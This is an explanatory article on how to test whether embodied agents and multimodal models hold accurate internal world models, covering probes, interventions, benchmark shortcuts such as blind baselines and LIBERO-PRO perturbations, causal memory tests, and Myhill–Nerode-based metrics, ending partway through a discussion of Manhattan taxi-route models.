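# How to Test Whether Embodied Agents Have Accurate Internal World Models

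## What an internal world model is and what a test must show

An embodied agent is a system that receives observations from an environment and acts in it. Warehouse robots and self-driving cars are embodied agents, and so is a multimodal language model (one that takes images as well as text) when it is connected to the controls of a simulated house. Some of these agents can find their way through buildings that were not in their training data. One explanation is that they have an internal world model, meaning an internal representation of the environment's states and of how actions change them. Another is that they learned many specific responses that happen to work in the places where they have been tested. The two explanations predict much the same behaviour in familiar conditions, but different behaviour when a door jams or somebody moves the furniture. An engineer deciding whether to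 use a robot in a hospital would therefore want to know which explanation is true.

### A robot in a three-room flat

Suppose a robot has to fetch a mug in a flat with a kitchen, a hall and a bedroom, with a door between each pair of rooms. The *state* of this environment is the set of facts at one moment that determine what can happen next: where the robot stands and which way it faces, which doors are open, and where the mug is. The robot's camera shows only the room it is in. Most real environments have this *partial observability*, meaning that the current observation does not reveal the whole state. The person running a test usually knows the actual state, called the *ground truth*, and scores the robot against it.

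Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the situation down in standard notation:

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, e), \qquad o_t \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, e), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g)$$

The next state depends on the present state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and the environment $e$ (for example, a particular flat). The observation $o_t$ depends on the state and the environment. The agent draws its action from a *policy* $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions given a task $g$ and the history $h_t$ of everything it has observed and done so far. The policy does not receive the true state as an input, so whatever the robot knows about the bedroom while it is in the kitchen has to come from $h_t$ or from information stored in its weights during training.

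Agents store that history in different ways. A recurrent network keeps a *recurrent state*, a fixed-length list of numbers that it recomputes at every step from the newest observation and the previous list. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) built agents of this kind in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. An agent based on a language model has a *context window*, the stretch of recent text and images that the model reads before each action. The model can no longer read anything that drops out of the window. Some agents also keep *written notes*, such as a file with the line "mug on bedroom shelf", and reread them later. Notes are the easiest of these for a tester to inspect, but an agent may act on information that differs from what it wrote.

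An agent's *belief* is its current estimate of the state, including the parts it cannot see. A belief can come in degrees, for example that a mug is probably in the bedroom but possibly in the hall. It differs from the world model, which holds for longer. The robot's world model might include the fact that mugs stay where they are until somebody moves them, while its belief is that this mug is on the bedroom shelf. If a flatmate takes the mug while the robot is in the kitchen, the belief becomes false, but the world model is still as accurate as before.

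### What counts as a world model

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. Zhu notes that people apply it to predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can count as containing a world model. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes explicit from implicit world models.

An *explicit world model* is a separate learned component that predicts what follows from an action and that a tester can run by itself. In the generic design Oh describes, an encoder compresses the current observation into a short code, a recurrent update combines that code with the chosen action and the past, a dynamics model samples the next code, and a decoder can turn codes back into pictures. Running the update and the dynamics model in a loop produces a *rollout*, an imagined sequence of events. The robot could roll out "through the hall"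 and "straight through the bedroom door" and compare the two before moving. *Planning* is choosing actions by first representing their future consequences.

An *implicit world model* sits in the weights or activations of a network that has no separate part for it. The typical *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions, has no predictor that can be run separately, so any world model it has is implicit. A tester can check an explicit model by feeding it an action and comparing its prediction with what really happens, but must still find out whether the policy uses the predictor. When there is no explicit model, the tester must first find out whether the network models the world at all.

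Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, offer the most careful definition for the implicit case, and they happen to illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner. Let $w$ be the real living room, $\alpha$ the camera that turns it into images, $f_1$ the first part of the network, and $\varphi$ a function that reduces the room to a floor plan with the robot's position on it. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function $g$ such that

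$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

In words, reading the floor plan off the network's activations gives the same answer as reading it off the room. Restricting $g$ to simple functions, such as linear ones, is important. Without this restriction, any network that preserved the information in its input would pass, because $g$ could compute the floor plan itself.

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could read the floor plan directly from the camera images, and "emergent" only if no such function could read it from the network's outputs. It is "causal" if its value determines at least part of what the network does.

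This definition concerns a system's internals, so perfect behaviour alone does not satisfy it. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe position from a lookup table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see no use in saying that such a program has a model of the game. (Other researchers do define world models by behaviour.) The definition also covers only states. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work, so a network could pass with a perfect floor plan and no representation of what happens when the robot pushes a door. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) acknowledges that the definition "remains debatable" and uses a different criterion, recovering the process that generates the data. A network that meets one of these definitions may not meet another. The definition at the top of this section requires action effects as well as states, so a decoded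 floor plan is about half of the evidence needed.

### Four claims in one phrase

"The agent has a world model" runs together four claims:

1. *Encoding*: something inside the agent carries the layout of the environment, or its dynamics.
2. *Accuracy*: what the agent encodes matches the ground truth.
3. *Revision*: the encoding changes when the world changes and the agent has had a chance to notice.
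4. *Use*: the encoding guides what the agent does.

The last three presuppose the first, but each can fail on its own. The robot might encode a flat with a fourth room that does not exist. It might encode the right flat, see somebody lock the bedroom door, and still encode the door as open. Or it might have a flawless, up-to-date floor plan that does not affect how it moves. Li and colleagues describe how this last failure can arise in a network whose internal state is split into two parts, with the world model in one part and the rest of the network reading only the other.

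Accuracy also comes in degrees, and a middling score is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues take an internal map that matches the world much better than chance, but far from perfectly, as evidence that a world model explains part of the behaviour and miscellaneous heuristics explain the rest. They point to a network trained on the board game Othello, in which researchers found both an internal representation of the board and various brittle heuristics.

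Researchers usually test encoding and accuracy with a *probe*, a small model trained to read a fact about the environment from the agent's frozen internal activations. Wijmans and colleagues trained a probe to tell whether an agent's last action had caused a collision, using only the memory of agents that had no collision sensor. It was right 98% of the time on data it had not seen, where guessing would score 50%. Probes need controls because a probe can score well by learning to work out the fact itself, or by using information already present in the agent's input, even if the agent has not worked out the fact.

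To show that an agent uses its world model, a tester needs an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the environment or to the agent's internal state, made to see what it causes. Examples include locking a door and overwriting some of the agent's activations while it runs. Li and colleagues cite a network that writes product reviews, in which Alec Radford and colleagues found a single neuron that tracked sentiment. The network wrote negative text when they held the neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

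Interventions on the environment also test whether the agent revises its model. They work best as *counterfactual tests*, in which the tester changes one thing, keeps the rest fixed, and observes what the agent does or predicts. For example, the tester might lock one door but keep the same flat, mug and starting point.

### Correspondence and exploitation

Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction between having a map and using one. Shea (2014), in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, argues that a representation must correspond in structure to what it represents, and that the system must exploit that correspondence. Shea adds the second requirement because the first is far too easy to satisfy alone, since with a free choice of mapping almost anything corresponds in structure to almost anything else.

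Shea (2018) points out in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that, under some mapping, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London correspond to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India, but nobody could use them to find their way. The great achievement of the Survey of India was to make maps that tied a relation map readers respond to (distance on paper) to a relation the colonial government cared about (distance on the ground). Shea defines a correspondence between a relation among internal items and a relation among things in the world as exploitable when the system's later processing is systematically sensitive to the internal relation and the worldly relation matters to the system's tasks. The system exploits the correspondence when the correspondence helps explain how the system performs those tasks.

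Shea's main positive example is the rat's hippocampus, which contains *place cells*, neurons that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots come to activate one another, and according to Shea the rat uses that pattern to pick short routes. The honeybee's dance is the contrasting example. Dances vary systematically with the direction of the food, but a bee that follows one dance does not compare it with others, so it does not use the relations between dances.

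A robot in the flat with one unit that activates in the kitchen and another that activates in the hall has two detectors. Artiga (2026) describes the contrast with detectors as central to this family of views. To have a map in Shea's sense, the robot would need some relation between the units that matches which rooms adjoin, and its choice of route would have to depend on that relation. So even a probe that accurately reads the current room from the robot's activations doesn't show whether the robot has a map. The rat example is also uncertain. Replying to critics, Shea accepted the philosopher Elisabeth Camp's point that more detail is needed to conclude that place cells amount to a map. These conditions don't separately require revision, so a robot that exploits a year-old floor plan would meet them as long as the plan still helped.

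### Rats, shortcuts and simpler explanations

Psychologists debated whether rats have internal models of their surroundings long before anyone asked this about robots. The behaviourists of the 1930s held that a rat in a maze learns a chain of responses, each triggered by what it senses at the time, while Edward Tolman thought that it learns where things are. In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days without food and then put food at the end. The rats' errors soon fell to the level of rats that had found food there all along, so they had learned something about the maze before their behaviour showed it. Tolman called this latent learning, and it is a reason not to infer ignorance from poor performance. In a detour experiment the same year, Tolman and Honzik blocked the shortest of three routes at a point beyond where the second route joined it, which closed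 both. Most of the rats went directly to the third route, although they had usually preferred the second.

The shortcut experiment, which became the most famous, tested whether rats could find a new route to food. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022) describes it. In 1946, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained rats to cross a round table, go down a walled alley and follow several turns to a food box. They then blocked the alley and attached 18 new paths radiating from the table. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 36% took the one pointing at the food, and only 9.5% took one of the two paths beside the old alley, where habit should have led them. Tolman later coined the term *cognitive map*, which here means a representation of a layout that is independent of the agent's viewpoint and supports new routes.

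However, the only light in the room was a lamp by the food box, and a rat could have walked towards it without any map. Tolman and colleagues answered that rats drawn to the lamp from an unfamiliar angle should also have chosen the paths on either side of the correct one, but the rats did not. Critics replied that rats with a map should have chosen those neighbouring paths too, because they also led close to the food.

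The result has not held up well. Kim reports that when Gentry, Brown and Kaplan repeated the experiment in 1947, none of their rats took the shortcut and 37.5% chose the paths beside the alley. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, rebuilt the maze in virtual reality for people. By Kim's tabulation, 20% of participants took the direct path with the lamp present and 5% without it, which is four people versus one in groups of twenty. The lamp cannot be the whole explanation either, since Gentry's rats did not follow it when it was moved. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed a dozen replications with rats, squirrel monkeys and humans and found shortcutting in 17% of the experiments.

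A successful shortcut would not settle the matter anyway. Bennett (1996), in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps*, lists three simpler explanations that an experimenter has to exclude:

- The route may not be new to the animal.
- The animal may recognise a familiar landmark from a new angle and walk towards it.
- The animal may use *path integration*, which Etienne, Maurer and Séguinot (1996), in *Path Integration in Mammals and Its Interaction with Visual Landmarks*, describe as keeping track of one's position relative to a fixed point, such as the place of departure, from signals that one's own movement generates.

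Thirty years ago, Bennett found no study of any animal, including humans, that had excluded all three, and proposed dropping the term "cognitive map". Kim cites a 2020 study in which bats flew home along straight routes that seem to have been new to them, though an unnoticed landmark may have guided them.

Recording from the brain does not remove the difficulty. Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues changed which rooms rats could pass between in a maze of four connected rooms. The rats adapted, but the activity of their place cells did not specifically reflect the change. Someone who recorded only those cells would have concluded that the rats had not revised their map, even though their behavior suggested that they had. Presumably the rats store the connections somewhere else.

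With artificial agents, testers can design the experiment to rule out at least some of the rival explanations. Wijmans and colleagues tested agents that could sense only their own movement, in houses that were new to them, so the agents had no lamp to walk towards and no landmark to recognise. This design could not exclude path integration, because the agents' input already included their position relative to the start. But an agent cannot work out where the walls are from its position alone, and when Wijmans and colleagues limited the agents' memory to a single step, success fell from about 95% to nearly zero.

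## Ruling out shortcuts before trusting a task score

Suppose the robot in the three-room flat fetches the mug in 19 of 20 trials. An accurate world model would explain that score, but so would a habit of going to the bedroom, if the mug is usually there. A *shortcut* is a strategy that scores well on a test without using the ability the test is meant to measure. Four shortcuts are common in tests of embodied agents, and each has a control that detects it.

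| Shortcut | What the robot would be doing | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from priors | Going to the bedroom because mugs are usually in bedrooms | Remove all sensory input, for example by blacking out the camera |
| Reacting to current input | Walking towards any mug it can see | Remove the memory, or show the agent one image at a time |
| Memorising training layouts | Repeating the movements that worked in this flat before | Use a flat that was not in training, or move the mug |
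| Storing information in the environment | Keeping to the left-hand wall after seeing that the mug is on the left | Alter the surroundings during the episode, for example by pushing the robot across the hall |

Blind and memoryless baselines test whether a task requires vision or memory. If an agent without a camera scores 80%, the task hardly requires vision, although another agent may still be using its camera. New layouts and altered surroundings test whether a particular agent relies on a shortcut, because they remove whatever the shortcut would depend on. It makes sense to run the baselines first, since they take little effort and there is little point in analysing an agent's behaviour on a task that a blind agent can do.

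### Guessing without looking

VSI-Bench is a set of 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes, such as how many chairs there are or how large the room is. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), some of whom had helped build VSI-Bench, measured how well a model can answer the questions without the video. They trained LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model, on 10,000 more questions made from other scenes with the benchmark's templates. Its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the video, and nearly as much without it, from 25.9 to 44.7. The higher score with the video is therefore weak evidence of better spatial reasoning.

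The model had learned regularities in the answers. The answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is "2", and some kinds of object, such as dishwashers, hardly vary in size. In CV-Bench, a related benchmark that asks which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of 64 questions. A model can learn such patterns without seeing the test set, because training questions from the same generator share them.

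An ordinary blind baseline misses much of this, since it shows only what a model can guess before it has learned the patterns. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend that designers train a text-only model on their own test set before releasing it. Their procedure splits the questions into five parts, trains the model on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until every question has a score. Training raised the text-only model's score on VSI-Bench from 24.7 to 42.7. They also tried the procedure on MMStar, whose designers had selected questions that require the image. Before training, the model scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. Training added 13.6 points on those VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar.

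Deleting the questions most open to shortcuts helps somewhat. Brown and colleagues used hand-written rules to remove 54% of VSI-Bench, which cut the trained model's blind score from 44.7 to 32.0 and its score with video from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap between the two scores grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. Some shortcuts clearly remain, because training still raised the model's blind score on the reduced set from 20.3 to 32.0.

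*Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) confirmed the problem with an even simpler method, solving a significant portion of VSI-Bench by guessing the average object and room sizes from the benchmark's own answers. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) adds that a model can keep up its score by always giving one common answer. It also cites an intervention that improved a model's spatial predictions even when a grey blank replaced the image, so blind controls are worth running on interventions as well as benchmarks.

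### Reacting to the current view

An agent that uses what it sees may still treat each moment separately. A tester can check for this by removing the agent's memory or, for a video model, showing it a single frame. *Cambrian-S* (2025) ran blind, single-frame and caption-only checks on popular video benchmarks and concluded that most of them test language and object recognition more than spatial reasoning. It then introduced two tests of *spatial supersensing*, roughly the ability to build a predictive model of a space from a long video. In the recall test, the designers insert an object such as a teddy bear at four places in a video lasting between ten minutes and four hours, and the model must give the order in which the places appeared. In the counting test, the model must count, for example, the different chairs in a long tour of many rooms.

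*Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (Udandarao, Karthik et al., 2025) showed that the recall test needs very little memory. The paper's program, NoSense, compares each frame separately with the name of the object and keeps only the four best matches. It then picks the answer whose list of places best fits those four frames in order. NoSense has no language model and no representation of space. It scored 98.3% on ten-minute videos, compared with 45% for the Cambrian-S model, and about 95% on four-hour videos.

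For the counting test, the Cambrian-S system cuts the video wherever the picture changes unexpectedly, counts the objects in each piece and combines the counts. This works as long as no room appears twice. Udandarao and colleagues joined each ten-minute video to copies of itself, which adds no new objects. The system's accuracy (a measure that gives partial credit for near misses) fell from 42.0% to 3.6% after two repeats and to zero after five. Its counts grew roughly in proportion to the number of repeats, which suggests that it counted the same objects again each time a room reappeared.

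Udandarao and colleagues printed a reply from the Cambrian-S team, who accepted the experiments as sound but disputed what NoSense implies. They compared the recall test to hiding a phrase in a long document to test a language model's attention, which is still a useful test even though a search function finds the phrase at once. They also said they had assumed that a model would not be given the question while processing the video. NoSense needs the question to choose which frames to keep. According to Udandarao and colleagues, though, the Cambrian-S system's own method for this test also uses the question to retrieve frames. The reply fairly defends the test as its designers meant it, but they admitted that they had not made the rule about the question clear. Withholding the question until the video ends would exclude NoSense in its present form. The team also conceded the failure on counting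 and explained that they had left out repeated scenes because including them makes a general solution much harder to find.

A newer benchmark, *Towards Spatial Supersensing in the Wild* (2026), tests models on more varied scenes and includes questions about whether two views show the same place. In July 2026, multimodal models still did poorly on it and tended to match individual frames when the viewpoint changed.

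Thompson (2026), in *Evaluating World Models in Embodied Question Answering*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, offers a more general way to see what such tests demand. Thompson sorts questions about an agent's experience by the least demanding process that is enough to answer them:

- *Selection* finds the relevant observation.
- *Clustering* groups nearby observations into a local unit, such as a room and its contents.
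- *Propagation* carries facts forward through the whole experience.

The question "What colour is the mug?" needs only selection in the flat, because one good frame answers it. If the flatmate puts the mug in a box and later carries the closed box to another room, "Where is the mug?" needs propagation, because no frame shows the mug in its new location.

Thompson found that prominent benchmarks consist mostly of selection questions, and built Campus-Bench to compare selection with propagation directly. It has three recordings of a campus, each several hours long, with both kinds of question about the same recordings. A frontier multimodal model with a long context window did well on selection but very poorly on propagation. When the same model built an external memory of places and their contents step by step and answered from that, it did much better on propagation and stayed competitive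 on selection.

Because the model and the recordings were the same in both conditions, poor vision is an unlikely explanation for the collapse. Thompson suggests that models struggle to maintain state internally. Building the memory may also have helped by giving the model more computation to work with, so the comparison does not isolate state-keeping completely. It does show why a high average can mislead if most of the questions need only one frame. (Counting how often an agent's next move is valid is a weak measure for a similar reason.)

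### Memorised layouts

Testing an agent only in familiar surroundings can make a narrow agent look general. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., DeepMind, 2020) compared two agents trained to collect a reward in a square room. The first trained with rewards placed anywhere in the room, and the second with rewards only in the southern quarter. When the reward was in the south, both agents collected it about 99% of the time. When it was elsewhere, the first agent was just as reliable, but the second succeeded 71% of the time in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north.

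The same thing happened on a larger scale with LIBERO, a popular benchmark in which a simulated robot arm carries out household tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that its test tasks have the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals as its training tasks. Only the starting positions differ, and so slightly that the difference is hard to see. Vision-language-action models were scoring above 90%. Zhou and colleagues asked them to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket and then altered the scene:

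- With a can of alphabet soup in place of the bottle, the arm picked up the soup.
- With the bottle gone, the arm reached for the place where it usually stood and grasped at the air.
- With "fdsgfdsgsd" as the instruction, the arm fetched the salad dressing as usual.

Another test moved objects by increasing distances. The scores of OpenVLA and π0, two widely used models, dropped to zero once the displacement passed 0.2 simulator units, while the newer π0.5 lasted until about 0.4.

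*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) changed seven features of the tasks one at a time. Moving the external camera cut π0's success rate from 94.2% to 15.8%, and starting the arm in a different pose cut it to 6.6%. Blacking out every camera reduced success to nearly zero across models. So the policies depended on vision and would have passed a blind control, even though many of them failed when the target object moved.

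Moving the external camera partly tests the robot's sensors, so a drop in score doesn't always mean that the agent has memorised a layout. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA with a second camera on the robot's wrist, still succeeded in 59.7% of trials after the external camera moved, while a version without the wrist camera succeeded in 16.8%.

A steady score doesn't always show that an agent understands its instructions, either. Fei and colleagues found that rewording the instructions did relatively little harm, but on one group of tasks OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instructions at all. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, and made similar substitutions in other tasks, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object. Stable behaviour counts in an agent's favour only when the correct behaviour has not changed. A good set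 of tests therefore pairs changes that should not affect what the agent does, such as a paraphrase, with changes that should, such as naming a different object.

Even "the object moved" can refer to different tests. *RageVLA* (2026) describes two in LIBERO-PRO. The leaderboard test swaps the starting areas of two objects and covers 40 tasks. The other slides the target along one axis of the table by increasing amounts and covers only ten. A policy that returns to a remembered spot will find nothing there after a large slide, but may find the wrong object after a swap.

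Scores on these benchmarks have risen sharply since 2025. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports 45.0% for its own policy on LIBERO-PRO's swapped positions and redirected instructions, compared with 0.3% for π0 and 11.0% for π0.5. On LIBERO-Plus, *ΔWAM* (2026) reaches 87.8% overall, although it remains weak on changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements. The strongest results come from a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports exceeds 95% on the LIBERO family, including LIBERO-PRO. Scores are also rising on other robot benchmarks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracked five of them and found that the share of tasks on which the best policy succeeds at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in the three months to November.

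Two features of the protocol make GPT-6 Astra's scores hard to read as evidence of a world model, although the model is evidently not replaying fixed movements. Before the test, it studied each task's training material and wrote itself notes, reference motions and code. This package helps most when the test resembles the training data. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on nine new families of manipulation tasks that require precise coordinated movement. The model succeeded in 4 of 36 scenes (11.1%) without demonstrations and in 50% with them.

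The model also had up to ten times the usual number of steps. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with many precise two-handed tasks, the extra steps roughly tripled its success rate, because it could notice a failed attempt and try again. An agent that can correct its mistakes has less need to predict them, so a tester interested in prediction should record the first attempt separately.

### Information stored in the environment

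An agent with no internal memory can behave as if it remembers something if it can leave itself a reminder. Déletang and colleagues built a small maze to show this. The agent sees a patch of grass or sand at the start of a wide corridor that ends in a junction. Grass means the reward is on the left, and sand means it is on the right. The agent sees only one tile in each direction, so the cue is out of sight by the time it has to turn.

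The experimenters trained two agents on this task. Agent A had a recurrent memory, while agent B was a network with no memory. Both nearly always reached the reward, and they took the same route, walking up the left side of the corridor after grass and the right side after sand, so an observer would have had no reason to think that they worked differently. An agent could solve the maze without an internal memory by going to the correct side while the cue was visible and then following the nearest wall, because its position would preserve the information from the cue.

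To separate the two explanations, Déletang and colleagues used a causal model with three variables. $F$ is the floor cue (grass $g$ or sand $s$), $P$ is the side of the corridor the agent is on midway, and $T$ is the end it finally reaches (left $l$ or right $r$). The cue can affect the final choice directly or through the agent's position:

$$\Pr(F,P,T)=\Pr(F)\,\Pr(P\mid F)\,\Pr(T\mid F,P)$$

If the agent stores the cue only in its position, there is no direct link from $F$ to $T$, and the last factor reduces to $\Pr(T\mid P)$. Runs in which the agent saw grass but was on the right could test this, but there are hardly any, because both agents were on the left after grass at least 98% of the time.

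The experimenters therefore created such runs by pushing the agent to the opposite wall after three steps and letting it continue. They ran the maze 1,000 times with the push and 1,000 times without. The notation $do(P=r)$ means that the experimenter sets the position to "right" regardless of the cue, which differs from observing that the agent happened to go right.

| Probability | Agent A (internal memory) | Agent B (no internal memory) |
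|---|---|---|
| $\Pr(T=l \mid F=g)$ | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| $\Pr(T=r \mid F=s)$ | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| $\Pr(P=l \mid F=g)$ | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| $\Pr(P=r \mid F=s)$ | 0.996 | 0.985 |
| $\Pr(T=l \mid do(P=r), F=g)$ | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| $\Pr(T=r \mid do(P=l), F=s)$ | 0.996 | 0.004 |

Agent A still reached the correct end after the push. Agent B carried on from its new position and usually ended up at the wrong end, in about 89% of runs after grass and more than 99% after sand. (The estimates start from a flat prior, which keeps them slightly below 1 even for an agent that never fails.)

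This experiment also shows a weakness in the memoryless baseline. The maze requires memory, but the agent can keep it outside itself. Agent B therefore scored about 98% with no internal memory, and a tester might have wrongly concluded that the maze requires no memory at all. The result is easier to interpret when a memoryless agent fails, as the blind navigation agents did when Wijmans and colleagues cut their memory to one step.

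Agent A's success shows only that it stored one fact internally, left or right, which is much less than a map of the maze. The test also depended on a good guess about where agent B stored the cue. If an agent stored the cue in the direction it faced, for example, pushing it sideways without turning it would not reveal this.

### What a humanoid's success rate leaves open

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) strongly protects against one shortcut, memorizing the practice scenes. Language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. On each task, a model has five practice episodes and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It is then scored on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, and Anthropic's Claude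 Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

Memorised layouts can't explain these results, because the scenes were new. The 61% is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can do several useful things in rooms it did not practise in, but its results varied widely by task. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and those three tasks account for 30 of its 61 successes. In the dishwasher task, all the models combined loaded only five dishes in 90 attempts, and no model ended the laundry task with anything in the drum.

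It is hard to infer much about an agent's world model from a very high or very low task score. An agent can add on an abacus using arithmetic and precise finger movements, and it has little to remember if the beads stay in view. A robot that fails at laundry may have an accurate belief about where the machine's drum is but be unable to grip a sock.

The score also depends on how the model gives its commands, so scores can differ even if the model knows the room equally well. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the same model succeeded in 9.7% of RoboDojo episodes when it had to specify joint angles, and in 18.1% when it could name a direction and a distance for the hand. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints themselves but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller.

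Adding controls could make the humanoid scenes more informative. Deleting the practice notes would show how much a model relies on them. Blacking out the head camera after a first look would show how much of the task the model can do using what it has stored, although a robot that needs vision to balance its grip might fail for that reason alone. Moving the box while the robot faces away would show whether it goes back to where the box was or looks for it again.

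## Testing whether behaviour fits one consistent world

Blacking out a camera or moving a box rules out one shortcut at a time. A more general test is whether an agent's behaviour fits a single consistent world. Suppose a robot enters the hall from the kitchen on one run and from the bedroom on another, and nothing else differs. It can make the same moves both times, so it should expect the same moves to be possible. If it is in the hall on one run and in the bedroom on the other, it can make different moves, so its expectations should differ.

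In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned these two expectations into measurements. They studied *sequence models*, networks trained to predict the next item in a sequence, which have no body or camera. Applying the tests to a robot requires several additions, but the logic is easier to follow without them.

### States, moves and distinguishing sequences

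Vafa and colleagues treat the world as a *deterministic finite automaton*, which has a finite set of states, a finite set of moves, and a rule that gives exactly one next state for each move in each state. An illegal move leads to a "reject" state that no move can leave. A sequence of moves is valid from a state if it never leads to the reject state.

A corridor with three cells (left, middle and right) is a small automaton of this kind. The moves are "east" and "west", and walking into an end wall is illegal. The sequence "east, east" is possible from the left cell but not from the middle one, so it distinguishes them. "East" alone does not, because both cells allow it. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, any two states in an automaton without redundant states have a sequence that distinguishes them. That sequence may be long. "West" distinguishes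 the left and middle cells in one move, but in a corridor of a hundred cells, all the inner cells allow both moves, so only a walk to one of the ends can distinguish them.

Let $L^W(q)$ be the set of sequences that are valid from state $q$ in the world $W$. The *Myhill–Nerode boundary* of two states contains the sequences that are valid from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, cut off at the move where the difference appears:

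$$\mathrm{MNB}^W(q_1,q_2)=\{a_1\dots a_k\in L^W(q_1)\setminus L^W(q_2)\;:\;a_1\dots a_j\in L^W(q_1)\cap L^W(q_2)\text{ for all }j<k\}$$

For the left and middle cells, the shortest sequence in the boundary is "east, east". The next is "east, west, east, east", which adds a round trip before the same two moves.

### Why legal next moves are weak evidence

Researchers usually test a sequence model against a known world by checking whether its top prediction for the next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the automaton that describes the world if, after every valid sequence, it allows exactly the legal next moves. But a model can be nearly always right without having recovered any of the automaton's structure.

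Their example is cumulative Connect-4. Players drop disks into seven columns, each $n$ disks high, until the board is full, whether or not anybody gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. Suppose a model always gives each column a probability of 1/7. With $n=1000$, each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 disks, so the share of board states with no full column is $(1000/1001)^7$, or about 99.3%. Every move is legal in those states, so the model is certain to make a legal move in over 99% of states without using any information about the board.

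Most long sequences may fail to distinguish two states, so using longer ones does not necessarily improve a test. Vafa and colleagues show two different boards that allow the same next moves. The shortest sequence that separates them has four moves, yet about $8.8\times10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both boards. A useful test therefore has to examine the boundary, where sequences first become legal from one state but not the other.

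### Compression and distinction

A sequence model $m$ gives a probability to each possible next move after a history $s$. Vafa and colleagues say that the model *accepts* a move if this probability is above a threshold $\epsilon$, which they usually set at 0.01. $L^m(s)$ is the set of continuations in which the model accepts every move. Two histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ then have a boundary according to the model, which the tester can compare with the true boundary between the states they lead to. Write $B_m$ for the model's boundary and $B_W$ for the true one. Let $D_m$ be the set of all continuations that the model accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$, and $D_W$ the set of all those that really are valid after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Then:

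$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B_W\cap D_m|}{|B_W|}$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|B_m\cap D_W|}{|B_m|}$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

The *distinction* metric applies both formulas to histories that end in different states. The *compression* metric applies precision to histories that end in the same state. These histories have no real difference between them, so a pair scores 1 if the model treats them alike and 0 if it distinguishes them in any way.

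Suppose a robot starts in the left-hand cell of the corridor, and its model counts moves east but ignores moves west. The histories "east" and "east, east, west" both end in the middle cell, but the model places the second in the right-hand cell. It therefore accepts another "east" after the first history and rejects it after the second, which is a compression error. The histories "east, west" and "east" end in the left-hand and middle cells, but the model places both in the middle. It misses every real difference between them, so its distinction recall is 0.

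Both metrics are necessary. A model that accepted every move after every history would have perfect compression but a distinction recall of 0, while one that stored every history as a separate state could make every distinction but fail on compression.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tried the metrics on a street map. They started from records of real taxi rides in Manhattan, which give the pickup and drop-off points, and represented the borough as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links. Each training sequence names an origin and a destination and then lists turns as compass directions, such as "N" or "SW". They generated three kinds of route and trained a separate transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on each:

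- *Shortest paths* between the two points, 2.9 million sequences.
- *Noisy shortest paths*, which are shortest once the experimenters add random traffic delays, 31 million sequences.
- *Random walks*, which take arbitrary legal turns, 91 million sequences.

Given pairs of points that were not in their training data, the models produced legal routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe identified the current intersection from the models' activations in more than 90% of cases.

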